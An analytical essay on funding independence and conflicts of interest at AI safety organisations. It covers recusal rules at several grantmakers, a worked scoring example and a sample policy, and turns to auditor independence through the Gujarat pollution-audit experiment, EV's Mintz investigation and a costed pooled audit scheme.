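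Accepting AI company money and disclosing it would cost about 0.4% of the budget in the first year and around $7,500 a year after that. Fixing a missed disclosure could easily cost as much. Epoch promised to contact FrontierMath's contributors individually after the row. An hour of staff time for each of 60 people would cost $7,500, not counting the loss of mathematicians who decide never to work with the organisation again.

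Refusing would cost the equivalent of 16% of the present budget, nearly all of it in lost income. The true loss depends on whether the organisation still does the testing. At $125 an hour, the company's $250,000 would pay for 2,000 hours of work. If the organisation turned down the job as well as the fee, it could use those hours for something else and would lose only the $150,000 in gifts. If it tested the models for free, as METR does, it would have to raise the whole $400,000 from other donors or do without about two members of staff.

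Refusing the extra $400,000 would also leave the organization more dependent on its grantmaker, which would still provide 80% of its income rather than 69%.

Whether to accept free tokens is a separate decision. If the organisation used $100,000 worth a year at list prices, paying for all of them would cost another 4% of its budget. It could instead accept free tokens only for testing the supplier's own models and pay for the rest. If a fifth of its use was ordinary engineering, it would then pay $20,000 a year.

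A cap like FAR.AI's would give up much less money. If the organisation limited fees and employees' gifts together to 10% of its income, it could accept about $278,000 of the $400,000 on offer, and the grantmaker's share would fall to 72%. It would have to turn away around $122,000, probably starting with the donations, because the fees at least come with a contract setting out what the company is buying.

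## Grantmakers who know their grantees: rules on recusal

Grantmakers' personal ties to applicants, such as a friendship, a shared house, a former job or a bad breakup, usually don't appear in the accounts the way a company's fee does. In AI safety, most people who could judge a project well have met the people running it. A funder that excluded everyone with a tie might have nobody left to decide, so it has to settle which ties are close enough to require recusal.

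Ordinary workplace policies deal with an employee who dates a colleague or gives a contract to her brother's company. Grantmakers have a further problem, because friends may see them as "someone who can hand out money to them and their friends", according to *COI policies for grantmakers* (2023), the reform project's survey of funders' rules on conflicts of interest (COIs). Its list of relationships to consider includes landlords, tenants, people who owe each other money, and anyone a grantmaker would find it awkward to refuse. It also includes people a grantmaker has argued with a lot online, since bias can hurt an applicant too. The advice also covers volunteers and informal advisers whose opinions a fund regularly seeks.

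### Which ties count, and who decides

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of relevant relationships and update it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, people they have mentored, and anyone who supports them financially. It doesn't mention housemates, though its catch-all for other interests could cover them. The legal team reviews each list and recommends a remedy, which can be telling the other approvers about the relationship, bringing in an independent reviewer, or fully recusing the person. The public version of the policy doesn't list any relationship that automatically requires recusal.

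Disclosing a conflict to the approvers is a weak remedy when only one person besides the investigator has to sign off, as is now typical at Coefficient Giving. The policy is firmer about board seats, discouraging staff from joining grantees' boards and suggesting that they attend as observers instead. It also gives staff a good reason to disclose conflicts, because they can be marked down at work for hiding one but never for declaring too many.

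EA Funds, which distributes donors' money through several specialist funds, adopted a stricter default in a working version of its policy. A fund manager who is romantically involved with an applicant, lives with them, or has a close friendship or working relationship with them tells the fund's chair, but need not say which of these applies. The manager then normally stays out of the discussion, the vote and the shared evaluation document so that colleagues can write frankly, though the manager can still answer their questions. The policy lets managers keep recusals out of public grant reports. The head of EA Funds later said that in practice he and the chairs were often more lenient, suggesting that managers take part as usual or join the discussion without voting.

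One of these funds, the Long-Term Future Fund, had earlier tried to define closeness in numbers in a 2020 draft policy published for comment, *Request for feedback draft of a COI policy for the long term*. Managers would have to recuse themselves if the applicant was a current partner, a partner from the past year or a close relative. They would only have to disclose an older relationship that had lasted more than two weeks or three dates, a close friendship (defined as roughly four hours a month together in small groups), or a joint project with at least $10,000 or 50 hours at stake. They could vote on a housemate's application, but the fund would publish the tie if it made the grant. With these thresholds, a manager would not have to decide alone whether a friend is "close".

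The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises the investor Jaan Tallinn through a group of outside "recommenders", who say how valuable each extra dollar would be to each applicant. In a 2021 round that distributed $9.6 million, the recommenders declared their ties to applicants at the start and voted on which ones were conflicts. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but couldn't join the discussion or fund that applicant. Software then gave each recommender repeated turns to allocate $1,000 to the applicant she thought would use it best. Money therefore went to projects that at least one recommender strongly favoured, even if the others had little enthusiasm for them.

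The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its 2026 round in detail on its website, but the description has no rule on conflicts of interest. The fund may have such a rule in its instructions to recommenders, but applicants couldn't check whether anyone follows it.

| Grantmaker | Ties that lead to recusal | Who decides | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | None named as automatic | Legal team recommends | No commitment to publish ties for each grant |
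| EA Funds, working policy | Close personal, work or housing ties, by default | Fund chair | Optional |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 draft | Close family; partners within the past year | Fund member, using set thresholds | Significant ties of members who still vote |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2021 round | Those the recommenders vote to treat as conflicts | The recommenders | No list of recusals in its 2025 results |

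The recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit that had applied for money. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $1,607,000 for MIRI. The six recommenders on the Main Track, where Bourgon and Soares sat, recommended only $46,000 of that, and a separate panel of three, the Freedom Track, recommended the remaining $1,561,000.

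Those figures are what one would expect if both men had recused themselves and a different panel had liked MIRI's work. But outsiders have to infer this, and they can't check the ties of three of the twelve recommenders, who were anonymous. A line under the table naming the recommenders who took no part in each decision would have shown whether any of the nine public ones had recused themselves.

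At EA Funds, a conflict of interest can involve the whole fund. According to EA Funds' *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*, managers closely associated with an applicant must recuse themselves from advocating for it. The fund had given money to CEA and might do so again, according to the same page. EA Funds has since merged into CEA. If CEA applied today, every manager would be judging an application from their own employer, and the fund would need to send it elsewhere.

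### Five evaluators and one application

Suppose a small research group asks a fund for $200,000. Five evaluators score applications out of ten, and the fund makes the grant if the average score is at least 6.5. One evaluator, Ravi, shared a house with the group's founder until two years ago and still sees her occasionally. Another, Joan, sits on the group's board. Mei, Tom and Sara have no ties to the group.

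A conventional foundation would exclude Joan immediately. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) bars anyone with a conflict from participating in the decision, and requires staff to disclose apparent and potential conflicts as well as actual ones. Ravi would have to disclose the friendship, and would also have to withdraw from the decision if the foundation judged it a conflict.

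The AI safety funders' rules are less clear about Ravi, because most of them were written with current housemates in mind. The table shows how the rules apply to the two cases. Coefficient Giving generally has an investigator and an approver instead of a panel, so its row covers the case where Ravi or Joan is investigating the grant.

| Rules | Ravi, former housemate | Joan, board member |
|---|---|---|
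| Hewlett Foundation | Takes no part if the tie is a conflict | Takes no part |
| Coefficient Giving | Probably discloses and continues, perhaps with a second reviewer | Probably hands over the investigation |
| EA Funds, working policy | Leaves if still a close friend; otherwise probably votes | Leaves by default, but can answer questions |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 draft | Scores, speaks and votes | Can't propose the grant, under a wider CEA policy |
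| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2021 round | Leaves if the others vote that he has a conflict | Almost certainly can't fund it, but can answer questions |
| Reform project's advice | Discloses, then scores, speaks and votes | Could share information without voting |

Now suppose Ravi gives the application 9, Joan 8, Mei 7, Tom 6 and Sara 5. The average of all five scores is 7.0, and the group gets its money. Without Joan's score the average is 6.75, which is still enough. Without Ravi's score as well, it falls to 6.0, and the fund rejects the application.

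So the grant depends on how the fund treats Ravi, who moved out two years ago. His score of 9 may reflect loyalty, or he may have watched the founder rescue a failing project and know something the application doesn't show. The fund can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

A voting rule can unintentionally give a recusal the same effect as a vote against the grant. If a grant needs three votes out of five and two evaluators recuse themselves, the other three must all vote for it. A fund that wants recusal to be neutral should require a majority of the remaining evaluators and set a minimum number who must remain.

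Small groups of evaluators will often fall below that minimum of three. If each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of a serious tie to any given applicant, fewer than three will remain for about 6% of applications. If the chance is 40%, this rises to about 32%. This calculation treats the ties as independent, but friends of one evaluator are often friends of the others, so a closely connected fund would probably run short of evaluators more often.

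When that happens, the EA Funds policy suggests forwarding the application to another good grantmaker. If that isn't practical, the policy favors having someone with a conflict evaluate the application over leaving it unevaluated, after the chair and executive director have discussed it carefully. Coefficient Giving also considers whether other reviewers are available when it chooses a remedy. Both approaches are practical, but they permit the most leniency in specialties where the fewest people know the work. Those are also the specialties where a small group of friends could most easily fund each other.

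### Does recusal remove the wrong people?

One critic of the Long-Term Future Fund's draft thought it obvious that close friends and active collaborators should recuse themselves, and that ordinary friendships should at least be disclosed. The draft's author replied that recusal was "a pretty bad tool" for the problem. At the fund, one person usually investigated a grant while the others provided basic oversight, so recusing that person often meant losing the only one who could assess the project in a reasonable time.

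His example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. As he understood it, several people at Open Philanthropy had worked on the project before it became CSET, and some later joined it. They also knew the most about the grants Open Philanthropy eventually made to it. He argued that strict recusal would have excluded them, and that it penalises grantmakers for getting to know promising projects early. Zach Robinson, EV's former US chief executive, similarly worried about its trustees recusing themselves too much.

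Another participant asked why a recused manager couldn't simply tell the others what he knew. The draft's author answered that in practice recused people stop arguing for a grant, and busy committees rarely learn everything those people know. In another exchange about the fund's rules, someone pointed out that the remaining members may end up voting on how much they trust their absent colleague. One suggestion was to hide the final discussion and votes from him, so that nobody has to vote against his friend in front of him.

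Ravi's knowledge of the founder is a strong reason to let him speak, but a much weaker reason to let him vote. If he knows that the founder rescued a failing project, he can write that down, and Mei can call two people who worked on it. The fund has less reason to rely on knowledge that he can't write down or that proves wrong when checked. Some of what he knows will be hard to put into words, so the fund will sometimes miss a good project.

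Loose rules also do harm, mostly to people who don't know the grantmakers. If friendship with a grantmaker noticeably improves an applicant's chances, ambitious researchers will spend time socializing with grantmakers, and capable people in other cities won't apply. For a similar reason, the survey recommends that grantmakers not ask out or date their grantees, so that nobody starts or stays in a relationship because it might affect their funding. An exception could apply after some time has passed and one of the two has changed roles. When a serious tie develops, the fund should tell the grantee that someone else will decide on any future application.

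Nobody in this debate had good evidence on whether grants to friends turn out worse. The draft's author planned to disclose ties for a while and let donors judge the results. A fund could test this more systematically by having an outsider rate 50 completed grants without knowing which involved a declared tie. If the grants to friends did just as well, the case for strict recusal would rest mainly on fairness and appearances.

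The volunteers who moderate the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, use a reasonable compromise. Under the *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* (2025), moderators are more likely to hand over a case the more serious their conflict is, but they may still provide input. If the conflict is major, such as one involving a romantic partner or employer, they should avoid even appearing to press for a result. A grantmaker could adopt the same scale and also require anyone who recuses themselves to submit their evidence in writing first.

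### Outside scorers, more funders and longer grants

An outside scorer can replace a recused evaluator for about $375 (three hours at $125 an hour), or about 0.2% of the $200,000 grant. The scorer should work in a neighbouring field or another country and have no application pending with the fund. She will know less than Ravi about the founder, but she can judge whether the method makes sense. The fund should choose her before it knows the other evaluators' scores, or its staff could pick someone likely to give the answer they want.

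Written reasons help too, especially when evaluators write them before they hear each other's views. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also marks a recommendation with one asterisk if a recommender wants to disown it publicly, and with two if at least two do. An evaluator who suspects favouritism can therefore record an objection without having to persuade the others.

A group with several funders depends less on whether any one evaluator likes it. Wise and colleagues thought a wider range of funders was more clearly beneficial than many of the reforms they had considered, but harder to achieve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to encourage groups to find other funders with matching pledges, which it pays only when a grantee raises money elsewhere. These pledges made up about 28% of its 2025 recommendations. GovAI, for example, had to raise $2.78 million from others to claim a pledge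 of $696,000. Established groups can meet conditions like that more easily than new ones.

Additional donors don't necessarily add independent judgment. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists, for other donors, the recommendations that Tallinn's money didn't cover. This helps good projects find money, but a donor who follows the list relies on the same twelve people. The fund also has about 40 "speculators", who make faster grants from a combined budget of roughly $20 million, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. A group normally needs one of these grants to be sure of consideration in the main process. Forty people are harder for one clique to control than five, but speculators may be anonymous, and Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses them.

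Longer grants also protect a group. If the example organisation has to renew its $2 million grant every year, a programme officer who has fallen out with the chief executive can threaten the renewal every year. A three-year grant of $6 million reduces that to once in three years, provided that the agreement lets the funder withhold a payment only for listed reasons such as misuse of money, lawbreaking or abandonment of the project. If the funder can cancel whenever its priorities change, the grant is more like three one-year grants.

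A promised exit payment would be cheaper for the funder. If the grantmaker promised to pay another $1 million if it decided not to renew, the organisation could keep running for about 31 weeks instead of ten. That would give it time to look for other donors, and staff could complain about the funder with less risk to their jobs.

If a grantmaker's loyalty to a friend tips the decision on a three-year grant, the friend gets money for three years instead of one, and the funder loses some of its ability to stop a badly run project. A fund should therefore apply stricter recusal rules to long grants and review the accounts every year, even when the next payment is already promised.

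### A one-page policy for the example organisation

The example organisation isn't mainly a grantmaker, but its staff also choose fellows, employees, contractors and a few small research grants. Suppose they make 20 such decisions a year. The core of their policy could read:

1. **Who this covers.** These rules apply to directors, staff, volunteers and outside advisers who help to choose anyone who will receive our money or a job.
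2. **What to declare.** Each January, and whenever something changes, tell the register-keeper about relatives, partners, housemates, close friends, debts, employers, board seats and job applications that could overlap with our decisions. Include ties that ended in the past two years. You may write "personal tie" without explaining it.
3. **When to leave.** Leave before scoring starts if the applicant is a relative, close friend, housemate, or partner from the past two years. Also leave if you work for, govern, have applied to or have money in the applicant's organisation. You may first write one page of facts and name people who can confirm them. After that, answer questions only in writing.
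4. **When to stay.** If the applicant is a former housemate, former colleague or ordinary friend, tell the other evaluators before anyone scores. Leave if two of them ask you to.
5. **Who settles doubts.** An outside director decides whether a tie requires recusal. If the tie is hers, the other outside director decides.
6. **How many must remain.** At least three people without a tie that requires recusal must decide, by majority. If there are too few, we bring in outside scorers. If we can't find any within four weeks, we refer the applicant elsewhere.
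7. **What we publish.** We name anyone who left a grant decision because of a job, board seat or financial interest. We publish personal recusals only as a yearly total.
8. **New relationships.** Don't start a romance with someone whose funding or job you influence. If a close tie develops anyway, hand over the case and tell the other person who will decide in future.
9. **Mistakes.** We never punish anyone for declaring too much. If someone declares a tie late, people without ties review the decision again. Deliberately hiding a tie is misconduct.

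Under clause 4, Ravi can score the application, although two of his colleagues could ask him to leave. That is a judgement call, and a group that expects many applications from former housemates might prefer to exclude them for two years. Clause 9's ban on hidden ties matters more than the exact cut-off, because colleagues can correct for a friendship only if they know about it.

The hours below include directors' time, priced at the same $125 as staff time.

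| Yearly task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations by 12 staff and four directors, 30 minutes each | 8 | $1,000 |
| Keeping the register and settling doubtful cases | 6 | $750 |
| Conflict checks before 20 decisions, 30 minutes each | 10 | $1,250 |
| Written evidence and extra reference calls for five decisions | 10 | $1,250 |
| Two outside scorers for each of three decisions, 3 hours each | 18 | $2,250 |
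| Yearly totals and review of the policy | 4 | $500 |
| Total | 56 | $7,000 |

This is about 0.3% of the budget. Adapting the policy would add roughly $3,000 in the first year, for 12 hours of staff time and three hours with a lawyer at $500 an hour. The lawyer should check clauses 2 and 8 in particular, because privacy and employment law limit what an organisation can ask about its staff's relationships.

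## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and the Mintz investigation

The example organisation's one-page policy relies on people declaring their ties and leaving the room when they should. An outside auditor could check whether they do, but the organisation would normally choose and pay that auditor, who would then have a reason to be lenient. Four economists measured the effect of this arrangement on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested an alternative. The law firm Mintz worked under the usual arrangement when it investigated Effective Ventures (EV) and its ties to FTX.

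### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to hire an outside firm every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

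The audits were poor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it gave most of them only a token review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a new scheme and left the other 240 under the old one. The new scheme worked as follows:

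1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

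Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants still under the old scheme, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

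The new scheme cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both schemes at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them. This is encouraging for a small field because it suggests that better incentives can improve audits without more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued, as auditors in the new scheme still put 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

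About six months after the last audits, plants in the new scheme also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary). The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power over a small breach, but it did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. So plants seem to have cut pollution where an honest report was most likely to bring these penalties.

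More checking doesn't achieve much if the findings have no consequences. Alongside the audit experiment, the researchers ran another in which the regulator's inspectors visited some plants about twice as often. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for one of their funders, describes the early results. The regulator issued more than twice as many citations, but costly penalties didn't rise noticeably, and any fall in pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

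### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the new scheme got all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the repeat readings. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, because reported pollution in the new scheme jumped just when the bonus began. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus, and something else that happened at the same time might have caused the jump.

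They suspect that the parts depend on each other. An auditor paid from a central pool would still want to please the plants if they could choose her the next year. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would skip measurements. If nobody repeated her readings, she could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

Under the old rules, Gujarat already certified its auditors and made plants change them after three years, but false reports were still common. Rotation probably does little if the next auditor also wants the plant to hire her.

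A charity should expect a smaller improvement than Gujarat's. Few audit markets can be as corrupt as Gujarat's was, and an accountancy firm with a licence and hundreds of clients has more to lose from a false report. Investigations are also harder to check, because a second investigator can't rerun an interview about what a trustee knew in 2022 as an inspector can easily repeat a pollution reading. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that auditors and their checkers might eventually start to collude. Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

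### The Mintz investigation

EV commissioned and paid for its own investigation. Zach Robinson, the chief executive of EV US, later said people had supported it for different reasons: to learn the facts in case FTX's bankruptcy estate took legal action, to show the Charity Commission that EV was being proactive, and to find out whether anyone involved in wrongdoing still held an influential position.

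Mintz's lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. They finished in September 2023, and in December Robinson announced that they had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including its trustees and project leaders, knew about the criminal fraud at FTX.

EV decided not to publish any more detail. Robinson said that publishing more could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal privilege, which lets a client keep its dealings with its lawyers from opponents in court. The investigation and related legal work cost over $750,000 in fees, not counting staff time. That is 30% of the example organisation's annual budget.

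| | Gujarat, old scheme | Gujarat, new scheme | Mintz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the examiner | The plant | A random draw | EV |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool | EV |
| Who repeated the work | Nobody, in most cases | Engineering colleges, for a fifth of readings | Nobody, as far as EV has said |
| Who received the findings | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | EV, which published the conclusion |

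Mintz's finding is probably still correct. Prosecutors, journalists and FTX's estate were examining the same events, so a false finding could have badly embarrassed the firm. EV also needed accurate answers for its defence. The Charity Commission, which EV neither chose nor paid, found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

But Mintz's published conclusion is narrow. People at EV could have known nothing about the fraud and still have heard worrying things about FTX's founder, or relied on his money more than was sensible. Readers can't tell whether the lawyers investigated either possibility.

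EV wanted the investigation both to help with its legal defence and to reassure other people, and these aims conflict. Staff may speak more freely to a lawyer whose notes will stay private, but outsiders then get little more than a one-sentence conclusion. A small group that needs both should commission two pieces of work. At the least, it should agree before the first interview that the investigator will write a public summary that the group can't edit.

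### Should there have been a public inquiry?

Several people in the effective altruism movement wanted a further investigation into its relationship with FTX. Some hoped to learn who had known what and when, so they could decide whom to trust. Others were more interested in how the movement's habits and institutions had contributed to the damage. They favoured something like airlines' reviews after accidents, in which investigators look for faults in procedures and avoid blaming individuals.

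Robinson thought an inquiry was unlikely to find much new, since courts, journalists and authors had already covered FTX at length, and some of the people asking for one hadn't seen everything that was public. Those who knew more had legal and reputational reasons to keep quiet. An investigator would probably have to promise them anonymity and leave out the details, which would make the report less convincing. Robinson also thought EV could put the money and time to better use.

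His strongest argument is that it is hard to get people to talk. Mintz could at least rely on EV's own staff and records, while an inquiry into the whole movement would have depended on people from many organisations volunteering to talk.

He also argued that sceptics wouldn't trust an investigator from an established EA organisation, and that one from outside the movement probably wouldn't understand it well enough to persuade its members. These objections rule out almost any investigator. They are also hard to reconcile with EV's reliance on Mintz, an outside law firm. An outsider could have led the inquiry with an adviser from the movement to explain who everyone was. Robinson also had a personal stake, because he ran EV US and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which an inquiry would have examined.

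The $750,000 included legal work that EV needed for its own protection, so it is a poor guide to what a review of procedures would have cost. A reviewer could have asked a dozen organisations how they had vetted FTX's money, what they would have done if it had stopped, and what they had changed since. Nobody would have had to admit wrongdoing. At $300 an hour, a 200-hour review would have cost $60,000.

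### Accounts, conduct and commitments

People use the word "audit" for at least three kinds of examination.

In an audit of accounts, an accountant tests whether the financial statements are accurate to within a margin called materiality, which might be $25,000 to $50,000 for the example organisation. Suppose the operations manager pays his girlfriend's firm $2,000 a month. The $24,000 total for the year falls below the margin, and the accounts may be accurate anyway, because the organisation did pay the firm and recorded the payments correctly. The auditor will usually also tell the board about weak financial controls. EV US changed its auditors after FTX collapsed and got better advice, including a list of controls to improve.

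An audit of conduct is an investigation into what particular people did and knew. Mintz's investigation and WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI were both of this kind. Such an audit can uncover bullying, retaliation or a cover-up, but a private investigator can't compel former staff to talk, and whoever writes the investigator's instructions can leave out awkward questions.

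An audit of commitments tests whether a group did what it said it would. The Gujarat audits were close to this, since they compared each plant with a fixed standard. An auditor could check whether Epoch AI told its contributors about industry funding, or whether FAR.AI kept its revenue from AI developers under 10%. At EV in 2022, an auditor would have found that trustees weren't filling in declarations of interests and that projects were spending grants before the money arrived. Few small groups pay for this kind of audit, though it is the easiest to define in advance and repeat.

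| Audit | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Large errors, missing money, weak controls | Small thefts, and improper payments with correct paperwork |
| Conduct | Misconduct and ignored warnings | Anything outside the investigator's instructions |
| Commitments | Missing declarations, hidden funders, broken spending rules | Harm that broke no promise |

### How people discover fraud

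*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. ACFE members investigated the cases between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. More than half of the tips came from employees, and almost a third came from customers and suppliers. Internal auditors found about 15% of the frauds, and managers found about 13% through reviews. External auditors, the kind a charity hires for its annual accounts, found only about 2%.

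The frauds that external auditors did find were large, with a median loss of $334,000, compared with $138,000 for frauds uncovered by tips. This fits accountants' focus on errors big enough to distort the accounts.

Nonprofits made up a tenth of the cases and had the lowest median loss of any type of organisation, at $69,000. That would still pay for about four months of one employee at the example organisation. Small groups seem to be at a disadvantage, because organisations with fewer than 100 staff had the highest median loss of any size, at $126,000. Seniority matters even more, with a median loss of $50,000 when an ordinary employee committed the fraud and $475,000 when an owner or executive did. A board that gets all its information from its chief executive is badly placed to notice executive fraud.

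The 2% figure understates how useful audits are. Knowing that an auditor is coming presumably deters some people from stealing, and ACFE's data can't include frauds that were deterred or never noticed. Organisations with formal ways to report concerns had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without, and found the fraud six months sooner. Organisations that had surprise audits lost roughly half as much as those that didn't. Well-run organisations are more likely to have both measures, so these comparisons probably exaggerate each measure's effect.

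A group worried mainly about theft should make it easy for staff and suppliers to report suspicions before it pays for a bigger audit. It could print an outside director's email address on every purchase order for almost nothing.

### When an audit is compulsory, and what it costs

American federal law requires an audit of any charity that spends $1 million or more of federal grant money in a year, but few AI safety groups receive that much. A large income alone doesn't trigger the federal requirement, so state rules matter more. California requires an audit once a charity's income reaches $2 million, not counting government grants. New York requires one from charities that raise money there and have an income above $1 million.

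For many years, the main audit threshold for charities in England and Wales was an income of £1 million, with a lower income threshold for those with large assets. The government planned to raise the main threshold to £1.5 million for financial years ending from about autumn 2026, so a charity with an income between the two figures should check which applies to its accounts. Smaller charities can usually have a lighter review, called an independent examination. Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own thresholds.

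The example organisation's $2.5 million is above all of these income thresholds. Fees vary a lot with location and the state of the bookkeeping, but a small charity might expect to pay $10,000 to $25,000 in the United States or £6,000 to £15,000 in England. A $15,000 accounts audit would take 0.6% of the example organisation's budget. The organisation would choose and pay the firm that gives an opinion on its accounts, and could replace that firm the next year.

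### A pooled scheme for 20 groups

Small groups could copy much of the Gujarat scheme by sharing auditors. Suppose 20 groups have combined budgets of $30 million a year. A levy of 0.5% of each group's budget would raise $150,000 a year. A group with a budget of $300,000 would pay $1,500, and the example organisation would pay $12,500. Groups would still buy their own financial audits where the law requires them. The shared scheme would check payments and commitments, which financial auditors mostly don't check.

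Auditors can remain independent even if the groups they audit are charged for the audits. Duflo and colleagues recommended that Gujarat fund its permanent pool by charging the plants. A plant would then have to pay, but it couldn't choose its auditor or withhold payment after a bad report.

| Yearly item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Spot checks at all 20 groups, 6 hours each at $150 | $18,000 |
| Full examinations at six groups, 60 hours each at $200 | $72,000 |
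| Second examiners repeating about a fifth of this work | $18,000 |
| Administrator, 160 hours at $125 | $20,000 |
| Reserve for investigating complaints | $22,000 |
| Total | $150,000 |

The share for repeat work is based on Gujarat, where repeat work cost about $180 a year per plant, or a fifth of the auditor's fee. If unspent, the reserve would reach $66,000 after three years. That could pay a lawyer for about 130 hours at $500 an hour, which is enough for an ordinary complaint but far too little for another investigation like Mintz's.

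#### Choosing the groups

Each year, the administrator would draw six of the 20 groups for a full examination. Groups examined last year would stay in the draw, so none could count on being skipped. A group would have about a one in three chance of going three years without a full examination, so every group would also get an unannounced spot check each year.

In a spot check, an examiner might pick ten payments and ask who approved them, who owns the suppliers and whether anyone declared a tie to them. In a full examination, she would test 40 payments, read the conflict-of-interest register, compare the group's public promises with its records and talk privately to a few junior staff.

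If the example organisation makes 400 payments a year and 12 go to the girlfriend's firm, a spot check has about a 27% chance of including at least one of the 12, and a full examination about a 72% chance. Allowing for the odds of being drawn, an examiner has about a 43% chance of seeing at least one of the invoices in a given year and 67% over two years. She would still have to notice something odd about it. ACFE found that false billing typically lasted 14 months before discovery, so these odds are decent, but the checks can't replace an employee who speaks up.

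#### Choosing and rotating the auditors

A committee of three people, independent of every member group and its main funder, would hire four accountancy firms. The members could nominate ten qualified people and choose the committee from them by lot. None of the four firms could sell other services to a member. A second draw would assign firms to groups, and no firm could audit the same group twice in a row.

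The drawback of rotation is that each new firm has to learn how the group works. Duflo and colleagues suggested that auditors might need to stay for more than a year when the accounts are complicated. The firms here would test a short list of payments and promises, so they should need less time to prepare.

Each firm would get a four-year contract, and one of the four places would open each year. The committee could end a contract early only for poor work or a breach of confidence. The firm would receive the last tenth of its fee once a second examiner had repeated part of its work and reached much the same results. This simple version of Gujarat's accuracy bonus works better for invoices than for interviews.

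#### Publishing the results

The examiner would send her draft to the group's whole board, which would have 30 days to correct mistakes and reply. The scheme would then publish a two-page summary and the reply within another 30 days, whatever the result. The examiner could leave out personal details, security risks and anything the police had asked her to hold back. The group could suggest cuts, but she would decide whether to make them.

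Publishing every result matters because a scheme that published only serious failures would come under pressure over what counted as serious. Publishing everything will be uncomfortable for small groups, and some critics will treat a missing signature like embezzlement. The summary should therefore say how much money was involved and whether the group has fixed the problem.

Groups could still shop for a softer auditor by leaving the scheme. To discourage this, they would join for three years at a time, and the scheme would announce every departure. Members might also vote for weaker rules, so any change should take effect a year after the vote and never apply to an examination already under way.

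The example organisation would probably spend another 16 hours a year on the checks, averaged over years when it is drawn and years when it isn't. With its levy, that comes to $14,500, or just under 0.6% of its budget. Setting up the scheme would take more work, and someone would have to persuade 20 chief executives to accept publicity they can't control.

### Would one grantmaker's money spoil it?

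A large grantmaker could easily pay the whole $150,000 so that the groups wouldn't have to pay the levy. But if it also supplied most of their income, the checks would no longer count as funder-independent audits. The practical effect would depend on what the examiners found.

The grantmaker would want to hear about theft. But if one of its programme officers had asked a grantee to keep quiet about a conflict of interest, the examiners would have to publish something damaging about the organisation that paid them. If their grant came up for renewal every year, they might well decide that the matter was outside their instructions.

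The grantmaker could reduce this problem by paying five years' costs in advance to a separate charity and giving up any right to take the money back, choose the committee or see reports early. This would cost $750,000, about what EV spent on Mintz and related legal work. The committee would be fairly safe from pressure for the first three years, but would then start to think about the next grant.

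The Gujarat trial doesn't settle whether a pool funded by a grantmaker would work. Research funders paid for the trial's pool, and they had no reason to care which plants looked bad. A grantmaker that chose the groups being audited has a reason to want them to look good, because bad results would reflect on its judgement.

The levy has a version of the same problem, because the groups would pay it largely out of their grants. If one grantmaker supplied 80% of their income, $120,000 of the $150,000 would come indirectly from that grantmaker. But the source of the money matters less here than the power to stop it, and the grantmaker couldn't easily cut off the auditors, because it would have to stop funding most of the 20 groups or openly forbid them to pay.

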